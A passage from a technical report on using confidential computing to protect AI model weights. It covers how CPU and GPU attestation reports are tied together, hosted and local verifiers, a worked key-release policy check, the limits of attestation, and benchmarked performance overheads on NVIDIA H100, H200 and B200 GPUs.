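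where ‖ means joining the data end to end and SHA-512 is a hash function with a 64-byte output. The verifier receives the three inputs, repeats the calculation and compares the answer with the value in the CPU's report. The operator can no longer swap in another GPU's report after the CPU has signed. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that works on this principle, placing the GPU's report and details of the machine in the user-data field of the TDX report.

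The hash proves only that the VM supplied that GPU report. A malicious program in the VM could fetch a report from a GPU elsewhere and hash that instead. The link between the VM and its GPU therefore depends on verifying that the VM runs a software version known to query the GPU it actually uses.

Another approach has the VM do the whole GPU check. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service in which the CPU's attestation covers the VM image, the application images and their startup commands. This software includes a GPU verifier, which lets vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, start only if the GPU is in production confidential mode and passes attestation. A remote user therefore verifies the VM and does not need to examine the GPU's evidence. This closes the gap in the two-server example, because the approved VM would not load anything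 onto the unprotected GPU.

Other systems combine the evidence at the verifier. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing applications across many confidential machines, includes GPU evidence in each machine's combined report and treats the CPU as the anchor. Intel's client collects CPU and GPU evidence separately and sends both in one request. Its sample result has detailed sections for TDX and for each GPU, but no field indicating that the CPU and GPUs belong to the same machine.

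Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff have proposed a common format for attestation results on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a joint result for the CPU, the VM and its GPUs. One field records whether the verifier has proof that all the parts belong together, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, so an owner's policy should release the key only when the field is present and set to "true". The format also includes a temporary public key from the VM, which the owner can use to encrypt secrets for the VM.

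The proposal is a working draft, not an IETF standard, and a July 2026 revision by Kostal and colleagues keeps two assumptions that limit its use. The first is that the hardware stays the same after setup, so the platform must prevent anyone from attaching another GPU to the running VM. The second is that GPUs don't share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink, which rules out the usual way of running a model too large for one GPU.

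An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can defeat all of these methods. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted Intel attestation keys through a physical attack, then passed off a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran an AI chat application that appeared to pass NVIDIA's checks but had no TEE protection.

The owner must also ensure that the key reaches the VM that passed, not an impostor. Some systems do this by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In 2026, researchers at TU Dresden published a flaw in one such method, now listed as CVE-2026-33697. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw does not affect the hardware's root of trust and recommends completing attestation before supplying secrets. Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells software that works this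 way.

### Who does the verifying

NVIDIA offers a local verifier and a hosted one, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). The local verifier usually runs inside the confidential VM, on the operator's machine. If nobody has attested that VM, the operator could replace the verifier with a program that approves everything. With NRAS, the VM sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, which compares it with the reference values and returns a signed token. The operator cannot forge this token, and the owner can check its signature from anywhere.

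NVIDIA labels its hosted option, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), "most secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. NRAS moves the verdict off the operator's machine, but it does not check the VM. The owner already has to trust NVIDIA to make the chip, certify its key, publish honest reference values and report revocations, and using NRAS means also trusting NVIDIA for the verdict.

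Intel Trust Authority, Intel's hosted verifier, checks the CPU evidence and by default forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. It then checks the token NVIDIA returns and includes it in its own. The owner receives a single token but no independent verification of either chip, because Intel checks its own CPU and NVIDIA checks its own GPU.

| Verifier | Who judges the GPU evidence | Trust needed beyond the chip makers' keys and reference values |
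|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's local verifier | Software in the VM | The VM's software, which the owner must attest separately |
| NRAS | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's hosted service |
| Intel Trust Authority, default | NVIDIA, through NRAS | Intel's and NVIDIA's hosted services |
| Intel Trust Authority with a local GPU verifier | Software deployed with Intel's service | Intel's service and the party that runs the GPU verifier |
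| Trustee | NRAS, in NVIDIA's recommended setup | The owner's own server and NRAS |

Trustee is a verifier and key server that an owner can run in a place it trusts. In the setup that NVIDIA documents, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, NRAS, and then releases secrets according to the owner's policy. The owner therefore makes the final decision on release but still depends on NVIDIA to check the evidence.

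All of these arrangements depend on NVIDIA's online services. Even with a local GPU verifier, Intel's system needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation status. By default, Intel returns no token if NRAS is down, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. These failures keep the weights safe, because a machine without a token gets no key, but they also prevent a restarted machine from serving the model. A site with no internet connection cannot get a fresh revocation answer in the normal way.

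According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA's attestation services also collect IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. This data could reveal the size or location of an owner's deployment to NVIDIA. NVIDIA also offers a version of the services for research and development, whose terms forbid production use.

Open-source verifiers let an owner inspect the code that makes the decision, but they can still have faults. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) identifies one in Veraison, an open-source verifier built around the IETF's roles. The fault is in the nonce check for TPM evidence, not NVIDIA's reports, but the same mistake in a GPU verifier would make the replay attack possible again. Even with an open-source verifier, NVIDIA's firmware remains closed, so an owner can confirm that its hash matches NVIDIA's manifest but cannot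 read the code to see what it does.

### A worked decision

Suppose an owner requires a minimum VBIOS version because an older one has a known flaw. An operator offers a single H100 in a confidential VM, and the verifier returns the values below. The example is invented, but the version numbers follow NVIDIA's format.

| Item | Owner's policy | Reported value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The number just sent | The same number | Pass |
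| GPU chip | GH100 (the chip in the H100) | GH100 | Pass |
| Certificates | Valid, none revoked | Valid, none revoked | Pass |
| Confidential mode | On, debugging disabled | On, debugging disabled | Pass |
| Driver | 550.127.05 | 550.127.05 | Pass |
| GPU measurements | Match NVIDIA's manifests | Match | Pass |
| VBIOS | 96.00.9F.00.01 or later | 96.00.61.00.01 | **Fail** |
| VM software | Approved measurement | Approved measurement | Pass |
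| CPU and GPU reports tied together | True | True | Pass |

The key-release policy should reject a GPU running old firmware with a known flaw, even if its measurements match. The verifier downloads the manifest for whichever firmware version the GPU reports, so genuine old firmware can match its own manifest for as long as NVIDIA keeps that manifest valid. NVIDIA's overall result could therefore be "true", and an owner who checked only that field would release the weights to the flawed GPU.

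Intel's example policies address this by listing the exact driver version, VBIOS version and GPU model to accept. An exact list is stricter than a minimum version, and the owner has to update the list whenever they approve a new release. In this case, the operator should install the newer VBIOS and reset the GPU. The owner then sends a new nonce and repeats the whole procedure, since the old report describes the old firmware.

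With several GPUs, one failure should block the release. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request. In one of its samples, one GPU passes but another's measurements fail, so the overall result is "false". The operator can then take the GPU that failed out of service.

The policy needs to check the CPU's version separately. In Intel's sample of a joint result, the GPUs pass while the CPU's status is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories. The sample in the May 2026 draft by Kostal and colleagues also has an out-of-date CPU, with two advisories, yet it gives both the CPU and the whole machine the favourable status "affirming". Owners should refuse such a machine unless they have read the advisories and decided that the flaws do not endanger their weights.

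### What a pass proves

A successful GPU attestation proves that a key certified by NVIDIA signed a fresh report, and that the measurements in the report match values NVIDIA has published. If the key has not leaked, the chip is genuine, its firmware is a known version, and confidential mode is on. A CPU report tied to the GPU report also shows that the driver runs in a confidential VM with known software.

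Passing attestation does not mean that the H100's memory is encrypted, although *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* and *C8s* both describe confidential mode on NVIDIA's GPUs as including memory encryption.

A measurement identifies software but does not test it for bugs. The approved version may have an undiscovered flaw, or one that the manufacturer knows about but has not yet reflected in its attestation results. According to a timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk, in 2022 computers vulnerable to published attacks on Intel's SGX kept a trusted status for months after disclosure.

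Attestation limits the operator's ability to substitute software, but somebody still has to review the software on the approved list. If the owner's staff dishonestly or carelessly approve a VM image that uploads the weights elsewhere, attestation will confirm only that this image is running. The same applies to firmware that NVIDIA signs.

The result also describes a single moment. The GPU's firmware cannot change without a reset, which wipes the weights, but an intruder can exploit a bug in the VM's running software without changing what the CPU measured at startup. Intel's sample token expires after five minutes, and the one in the draft by Kostal and colleagues lasts eight hours. The network in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* repeats its attestation about every 72 minutes. Repeating the attestation can catch a changed configuration, but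 it cannot undo a leak of the weights.

A standard report also doesn't show where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes this limit of NVIDIA's scheme, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes how an operator could exploit a similar gap by running the VM on its own hardware and relaying requests for location evidence to an honest machine in a recognised data centre. Location matters because the chip makers don't promise protection against serious physical attacks, and a report from a machine in a locked facility looks the same as one from a machine on an attacker's workbench.

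An owner can narrow this gap by accepting only machines it already knows. NVIDIA's attestation results include an identifier for each GPU, and TDX results can include one for the physical platform, so the owner can compare both with a list made when the hardware was installed. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain-related services are adopting such lists or other checks on location. The owner must still trust whoever recorded the identifiers and the guards at the site, because a listed machine can pass attestation while someone records the traffic to its memory chips.

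## Performance cost on a single H100

Confidential mode slows a model down, so operators need more GPUs to serve the same number of users. Most published tests found a throughput loss between almost nothing and about a fifth when one model stays in the H100's memory. The loss reaches a third or more if the server keeps switching between models, and it can approach 90% if the weights don't fit in GPU memory.

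### Where the time goes

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's arithmetic, because the H100 computes on unencrypted weights in its own memory. It does slow the transfer of data and commands between the CPU and the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) compared performance with confidential computing on and off on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Calculations and GPU memory access ran at close to normal speed, but copying from the VM to the GPU slowed from 55 to 10 gigabytes per second.

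Copying slows because the CPU first has to write an encrypted copy of the data into the staging buffer. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 32 MB blocks moved at 5.8 GB/s on an H100 with confidential mode on, compared with 55.3 GB/s with it off. Without confidential mode, a request to copy 32 MB returned after 1.4 microseconds, so the program could prepare its next step while the data moved. With the mode on, the same request took 5,252 microseconds to return because the program had to wait for the encryption.

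Generating text also requires many small transfers. For each token, the CPU launches a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out a stage of the calculation on the GPU, and the GPU sends back the result. Gu and colleagues explain that confidential mode encrypts each kernel's arguments as well as bulk data. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) measured kernel launches up to 5.31 times slower in confidential mode.

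Sending small transfers in parallel saves almost no time. On the H200, Yin and Wang found that a 32-byte copy took 35 microseconds with one queue and 34 microseconds with sixteen. They conclude that a program's transfers share a few secure channels and pass through them one after another.

Attestation adds a delay only at the start. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) reports a delay of two to six seconds per chat on Azure, including the requests to Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services. In *EnclaveX*, attesting a TDX virtual machine and an H200 took about 1.2 seconds with the verifier on the same server.

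### Throughput and latency

Throughput is the amount of work a server completes per second, in tokens or in requests. Time to first token runs from a request's arrival to the first token of the answer, and includes any wait in a queue and the processing of the prompt. Time per output token is the average gap between the tokens that follow. An answer of n tokens therefore takes about

time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token.

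For a short answer the first term matters most, and for a long one the second.

If confidential computing reduces throughput from 100 to 80 tokens per second, the loss is 20% of the unprotected throughput. Some studies divide by the confidential throughput instead and get 25%, which is the extra capacity an operator needs to make up the loss (80 × 1.25 = 100).

### An H100 under Intel TDX

The most recent detailed test of an H100 is reported in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (July 2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, part of Mozilla. They ran Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without confidential computing on a rented Google Cloud machine with one 80 GB H100, 26 virtual CPUs and 234 GB of memory. They first sent requests at a fixed rate of ten per second for Mistral and five per second for Qwen.

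| Measure (average) | Mistral-7B, off | Mistral-7B, on | Qwen3-30B-A3B, off | Qwen3-30B-A3B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total throughput, tokens per second | 1,459 | 1,239 (−15.0%) | 994 | 820 (−17.5%) |
| Time to first token, seconds | 280 | 341 (+21.8%) | 395 | 504 (+27.8%) |
| Time per output token, milliseconds | 35.1 | 39.7 (+13.2%) | 19.9 | 22.8 (+14.5%) |

Waits of several minutes for a first token mean that the server was overloaded. The speed and duration of each request imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, so ten requests per second required about 10,000 tokens per second from a machine that could produce about 1,500. Requests spent nearly all of the time to first token in the queue. The queue moves more slowly when throughput falls, which accounts for most of the 21.8% and 27.8% increases. These increases don't measure how quickly a confidential H100 responds when it has spare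 capacity.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finished. With 100 Mistral requests in progress, throughput fell 14.3%, from 1.54 to 1.32 requests per second. The median request took 12.3% to 15.6% longer across the load levels they tried.

Qwen reached its limit at a lower load in confidential mode. Throughput stopped rising at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while the unprotected server's throughput rose to 1.01 with 40. At 32 requests, only the confidential server was full, so its median time to first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for the unprotected server. At 40 and 50 requests, with both servers full, the difference was only 9.7%. An operator who tests only at light load could therefore buy too few GPUs.

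Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity, but they caution that size alone may not explain the difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B is an awkward test of this idea because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about three billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. It therefore does less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B, so the delay from each crossing takes up a larger share of the time.

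The study recommends initially reserving 15–25% more throughput capacity, then testing with real traffic. Based on its fixed-rate results, Mistral would need 17.7% more capacity and Qwen 21.1% more. The study reports averages and medians but not the delays of the slowest requests, and it did not profile the hardware to find the cause of the performance loss. Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the VM, was off, so the tested machine was less secure than a careful model owner would require.

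### Repeatedly loading weights

An operator may keep several models on disk and load each one when requests for it arrive. Every swap sends a full set of weights through the staging buffer. At the speeds Tan and colleagues measured, copying Llama-3.1-8B's 16 GB of weights would take about 0.3 seconds without confidential mode and 2.8 seconds with it.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with three models of seven or eight billion parameters and one H100 that could hold only one model at a time. In each 20-minute run, requests arrived irregularly, in bursts, or at a rate that rose and then fell. The paper also tested several scheduling rules, such as waiting for a full batch of requests for one model before loading it.

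Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 31–41% (throughput was 45–70% higher without it). The loss came from loading models, because the GPU processed requests at the same rate in both modes once a model had loaded. Even without confidential mode, the GPU spent less than half its time producing answers and most of the rest loading weights. Bursts of requests caused the longest delays.

| Time allowed per request | Finished in time, mode off | Finished in time, mode on |
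|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The slower loading matters little to a service that can take 80 seconds to answer. If it must answer sooner, giving each model its own GPU would avoid most of the slowdown. Smaller, more frequent batches met more deadlines, but larger ones gave much higher throughput, so the best scheduling rule depends on the service's aim.

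### The 2024 Phala Network study

An earlier study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), reported a much lower loss, below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for large models and long inputs. Most of its authors worked at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, and one worked at io.net. A grant from io.net and the IOG Foundation paid for the work.

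In one set of tests, vLLM ran on an H100 with 94 GB of memory. With one request at a time, confidential computing reduced the throughput of Llama-3.1-8B from 132.4 to 123.3 tokens per second (6.9%) and that of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 from 69.8 to 66.6 (4.6%). Llama-3.1-70B showed no measurable loss. Time to first token rose more, by 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and 18% for Phi-3, though by less than 10 milliseconds in each case. On an H200, the throughput losses were somewhat larger, at 8.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.2% for Phi-3 and 2.3% for Llama-3.1-70B.

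The H100 speeds imply that confidential mode added about 0.6 milliseconds per token for the smaller Llama and 0.7 for Phi-3. A nearly constant delay explains why the percentage slowdown shrinks as models grow. It also makes the result for the 70-billion-parameter model less informative, because that model produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. The researchers had compressed its weights to four bits each, about 35 GB in total, which this GPU can read from memory in about nine milliseconds. The software was therefore running the model far slower than the hardware allows. A faster setup that took 20 milliseconds per token would lose about 3% to the same delay.

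Later tests under similar conditions are consistent with the 7% figure. *Confidential LLM Inference*, which Intel partly funded, reports performance losses of 4.4–7.5% for Llama 2 7B on an Azure H100, with smaller losses as batches and inputs grew. Biderman and colleagues found a slowdown of about 4.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model handling 4 to 16 requests at once, and an average slowdown of 0.3% across all batch sizes for a 32-billion-parameter model.

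Smaller or faster models lose more performance. Biderman and colleagues measured an average loss of 22% with a three-billion-parameter model. They also found that overhead rose significantly once batches reached 32 requests, whereas it declined steadily in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They did not explain the rise. *EnclaveX* reports throughput overheads of 35.0–62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200. That test used eight-bit weights and TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's optimised serving software, which both reduce the GPU's share of each step. The server was a pre-production unit, so machines on sale may perform differently. Given these results and the 15.0% and 17.5% losses in the Mozilla test, the 7% figure applies only to moderately sized models on software of ordinary speed.

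### PipeLLM's encryption in advance

Confidential mode reduces performance most when a model is too large for the GPU's memory. OPT-66B, an older open model, needs about 132 GB for its weights, but the H100 that Tan and colleagues used has 80 GB. FlexGen can still run the model by keeping some layers in the VM's memory and copying them to the GPU each time they are needed. Tan and colleagues found that confidential mode cut FlexGen's throughput by 82.8–88.2%.

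A model that fits in GPU memory can run into the same problem. While generating text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache. Under heavy load, vLLM runs out of GPU memory, pauses some requests and moves their caches to the VM. With OPT-30B, whose weights fill 60 GB, moving the caches in confidential mode reduced performance by 33.3–52.8%.

In both cases, the CPU starts encrypting a block only when the program requests it, and the GPU sits idle until the block arrives. PipeLLM predicts which block the program will request next and encrypts it while the GPU is still working on the previous one. It needs no changes to the model or the serving software.

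The prediction relies on that software reloading data in a regular order. FlexGen reloads layers in the same order for every token, so if layers 1, 3 and 4 are outside the GPU, layer 3 follows layer 1 each time. When vLLM moves whole requests out, it usually brings the last one back first. PipeLLM recognises these transfers by their size, since they are usually larger than 128 KB and other transfers are usually smaller than 8 KB.

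A block encrypted early may be out of date by the time the GPU needs it. PipeLLM therefore makes the original data read-only after encrypting it. If the program tries to change the data, the processor raises a fault and PipeLLM does not use the old ciphertext. Before sending a block, PipeLLM also checks that the address and length match the program's request.

The message counter is harder to handle. The GPU accepts a block only if the VM encrypted it with the counter's current value, so PipeLLM must predict that value as well as the block. Suppose the counter is at 1 and PipeLLM has encrypted blocks A, B and C for values 1, 2 and 3, but the program requests C and then A. PipeLLM delays C and sends A first, which moves the counter to 2. It then discards B's ciphertext, sends a one-byte dummy message to move the counter to 3, and sends C. This reordering is safe because the program waits for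 the whole group of copies before using any of them. If the counter has already passed a block's value, PipeLLM must encrypt that block again.

Prepared blocks stay in the VM's private memory until PipeLLM has checked them. Otherwise the host could see both B's discarded ciphertext and the dummy message, which are encrypted with the same value, 2, and AES-GCM is not secure if a value repeats. When data returns from the GPU, PipeLLM lets the program continue before decrypting it, and blocks access to the data until it is decrypted.

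Tan and colleagues compared PipeLLM with an unprotected H100 and with NVIDIA's standard confidential mode.

| Workload | Loss in standard confidential mode | Loss with PipeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| FlexGen, weights outside the GPU (OPT-66B and a compressed OPT-175B) | 82.8–88.2% | Under 19.6% |
| vLLM, moving caches (OPT-30B) | 33.3–52.8% | 5.2–14.2% |

Some of the FlexGen improvement comes from using several CPU threads for encryption, which the standard mode could also do. In the vLLM test, however, PipeLLM with two threads outperformed the standard mode with four. When the researchers made every prediction of the order wrong, performance dropped by only 8.3%. The dummy messages reveal to the host that the server is moving data and how often PipeLLM's predictions are wrong. Tan and colleagues say the security effect of this leak needs more research.

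*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey from October, still presents PipeLLM as a software remedy for transfer overhead. PipeLLM remains relevant to models too large for GPU memory, but it does not address small transfers, which cause much of the slowdown when a model fits. Yin and Wang also dispute that encryption speed is the main limit. On newer Blackwell hardware, disabling the CPU's widest encryption instructions reduced copying speed by only 3.4%, so they attribute the limit to the shared secure channels. PipeLLM's results partly support this view, since copying still peaked at about 40 GB/s after PipeLLM removed the wait for encryption.

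By default, vLLM prepares its next step while the last results are still returning from the GPU, but in confidential mode, copying those results blocks the program. Yin and Wang moved that wait to a separate thread, which raised confidential throughput on the H200 by 6–7%.

Unified virtual memory lets the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses and moves data when the GPU needs data that isn't in its memory. In the worst case Yang and colleagues measured, a kernel using it ran about 164,000 times slower in confidential mode. In *LÆGIS*, Yang and Jog (2026) attribute the heavy overhead to moving data only after the GPU has stopped to wait for it.

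### Why the percentages disagree

The table gives throughput losses against the unprotected run, except for *EnclaveX*, whose published range is ambiguous.

| Test | Model | Workload | Baseline | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | Same machine type, not confidential | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | Same machine type, not confidential | 17.5% |
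| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, H100 | Three models, 7–8 billion parameters | Repeated model swaps | Confidential mode off | 31–41% |
| Zhu and colleagues, H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | One request at a time | Confidential mode off | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues, H100 | Llama-3.1-70B, four-bit | One request at a time | Confidential mode off | About 0% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference*, H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | Ordinary Azure VM with an H100 | 4.4–7.5% |
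| Biderman and colleagues, H100 | 3 billion parameters | Average over batches of 1–128 | Confidential mode off | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues, H100 | 32 billion parameters | Average over batches of 1–128 | Confidential mode off | 0.3% |
| *EnclaveX*, H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, eight-bit | Batches of 1–64 | Ordinary VM without TDX | 35.0–62.8% |
| Yin and Wang, H200 | Qwen3.6-27B, eight-bit | vLLM's default scheduling | Ordinary VM, same GPU | 11.2% |
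| Tan and colleagues, H100 | OPT-66B and OPT-175B | Weights outside the GPU | Confidential mode off | 82.8–88.2% |

Much of the variation in overhead reflects how long the GPU works between data transfers to or from the CPU. A large model that stays in GPU memory does a lot of arithmetic for each small transfer, while FlexGen moves gigabytes of weights for every step. The tests also use different baselines. Comparing against an ordinary VM includes the slowdown from the CPU's protection, which a test that changes only the GPU's setting leaves out.

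The throughput losses reported in *EnclaveX* also conflict with its latency figures. Time per output token rose by at most 73.9%, which would cut throughput by about 42%, not the reported 62.8%. If the percentages were calculated relative to throughput in the confidential run, the true losses are about 26–39%, still far above the Phala result for the same model.

The measured throughput loss from confidential computing can depend on the baseline, even on one GPU with one model. When Yin and Wang turned off vLLM's overlapping of steps in both modes, the H200's loss fell from 11.2% to 1.3%, mostly because the unprotected server slowed from 3,497 to 3,174 tokens per second. Confidential throughput rose only from 3,106 to 3,133.

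## Blackwell GPUs: encrypted links between chips and their cost

The tests above ran each model on one GPU, but the largest models need several. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 GB, which is more than twelve 80 GB H100s can hold, not counting the KV cache. Developers therefore split such a model across GPUs, which exchange partial results many times per token.

In a typical server, eight GPUs exchange these results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, which runs through routing chips called NVSwitches. This traffic doesn't pass through the staging buffer, so the encryption between the VM and the GPU doesn't cover it.

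### Eight Hopper GPUs with plaintext NVLink

At first, confidential mode worked with only one H100 per VM. An eight-GPU mode called Protected PCIe came with CUDA 12.8, which NVIDIA announced in January 2025. In this mode, the operator assigns all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to one VM, and attestation covers all of them.

Protected PCIe encrypts data between the VM and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. NVIDIA wrote in its release announcement that it had removed NVLink encryption "to improve performance". The firewalls still keep the host's software out, but someone who attached a probe to the NVLink wiring could read the traffic.

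A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms this and calls it an explicit trade-off between performance and security. It adds that equipment to decode NVLink may be hard to find because NVLink is proprietary, that an attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that the probe might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. However, a well-funded attacker with control of the building could work on these obstacles for a long time.

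While a model serves requests, each GPU normally keeps its own share of the weights and sends only partial results to the others. A probe on NVLink would therefore record values computed from the weights and the user's prompt, rather than the weights themselves. Both the model owner and the user want to hide these values.

### What Blackwell adds and what works today

Blackwell GPUs have hardware in NVLink itself that encrypts traffic between chips, so a probe on the wiring would record only ciphertext. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, the hardware encrypts and decrypts at close to the link's full speed.

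Software support came after the hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs in one VM and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still listed support for only one B200 per VM. A user in the forum thread later reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* list for confidential containers now includes the B200 in both single-GPU and multi-GPU form, and the *Release Notes* for the same software add the newer B300. In these setups the operator must put every GPU on the server into confidential mode and give them all to one VM, so two customers cannot share a server.

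Blackwell's other addition is meant to replace the staging buffer. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a device read and write a confidential VM's private memory once the two have established trust. Under a second standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware encrypts the PCIe connection. The GPU could then fetch weights directly from the VM.

The CPU, GPU, firmware and drivers all have to support TDISP and IDE, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU has to let the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur present this approach as an alternative to the staging buffer in one passage and as something for "the future" in another. It was still not in general use ten months later, in June 2026, when Verma and Drean wrote in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that TDISP was waiting for support elsewhere,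 including in the Linux kernel. Their company, Tinfoil, runs AI models in confidential VMs for customers.

In mid-2026, a B200 server could encrypt NVLink traffic, but its weights and commands still passed through the staging buffer. The weights also remain unencrypted in the GPU's HBM, as on the H100.

### The Vera Rubin generation

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area from eight GPUs to a whole rack. NVIDIA's product page describes one security domain that covers 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. Encryption also has to handle more traffic, since VentureBeat lists Rubin's NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, twice Blackwell's.

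NVIDIA said at its 2026 Taipei conference that production shipments of Rubin would begin that autumn. By early December, NVIDIA's product page listed Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing. NVIDIA claimed "near-native performance" there but gave no measurements. Rubin is not on the list of validated platforms for confidential containers. A model owner can therefore plan for a protected rack, but there is no published figure for its overhead.

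| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs protected together | 1 or 8 | Up to 8 | 72, according to NVIDIA |
| NVLink traffic | Plaintext | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain, according to NVIDIA |
| Path between CPU and GPU | Staging buffer | Staging buffer, until TDISP is usable | NVLink-C2C, a direct link between chips |
| Public multi-GPU measurements | Yes | Yes | None from NVIDIA |

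### Paired tests on eight B200s

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (June 2026) reports the most detailed test of this protection's performance overhead. Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid, who wrote the paper, work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential AI services and benefits if customers believe the overhead is small.

The tests ran on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s. Each workload ran once in a TDX VM with the GPU's confidential mode on, and once in an ordinary VM with it off, using the same disks and GPUs. The testers rebooted between runs because an earlier test had left a GPU in a bad state, which made a 2% loss look like 16%.

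| Model | GPUs | Serving software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | Standard SGLang, no overlap between steps | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard SGLang, with overlap | 34.4–38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Patched SGLang | About 0% at most loads, up to 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | Patched SGLang | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Patched SGLang | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |

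SGLang, an open-source serving program, overlaps its steps as vLLM does, and in confidential mode it also stalls while copying each token back to the CPU. With 64 requests in progress, GPU utilisation while running Qwen3-8B fell from 74% to 57%. Nemotron's design prevents this overlap even without confidential mode, so these stalls had little effect on it.

Like Yin and Wang's change to vLLM, the patches move the copy to a separate thread. They also stop the program from requesting pinned memory, a type of CPU memory that normally speeds up transfers but brings no benefit in confidential mode. SGLang times several versions of a GPU program and keeps the fastest. Confidential mode disables the usual timer because precise timings could leak information, so the patched software uses a different clock on the GPU.

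On a single GPU, the patches reduced time per output token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, close to the 5.48 milliseconds that Qwen3-8B took without protection. This is better evidence of their effect than the table, where the unpatched result comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and the patched one from a 72-billion-parameter model. A larger model would lose less performance even without the patches.

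The 1–3% headline also depends on the workload. For MiniMax, it applies to 32 simultaneous requests with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With the same prompts and eight GPUs, shorter answers cost more:

| Answer length, tokens | Throughput loss |
|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

Each row is a single run, and single runs vary by about two percentage points. The losses of 2.8% and 3.6% come from repeating the last case five times in each of two sessions. The loss levelled off at 5.4% with 64 or more simultaneous requests.

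MiniMax is also an easy model to split. Its 229 billion weights occupy about 115 GB at four bits each and could fit on one B200. It uses only six billion of them for each token. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. An operator running a frontier model that needs every GPU in the server can't halve the number of GPUs to reduce the overhead.

### A decoding step with 185 submissions

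Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program to find out which steps confidential mode slows down. Confidential mode raised the time to submit one command to the GPU, usually a kernel launch, from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. It added almost no time to waiting for the GPU to finish.

They then applied this figure to vLLM running a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight requests at a time. Without protection, each step took 4.51 milliseconds and produced one token per request. The study puts the number of submissions in a step at about 185, which gives an added delay of

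185 × 12 µs = 2,220 µs = 2.22 ms.

The step should therefore take 4.51 + 2.22 = 6.73 milliseconds. That is 49% longer, and throughput falls by 33%.

CUDA graphs can remove most of this delay. With a CUDA graph, the program records a sequence of kernels once and then starts the whole sequence with one command. If vLLM could capture the entire step this way, it would pay the extra cost once:

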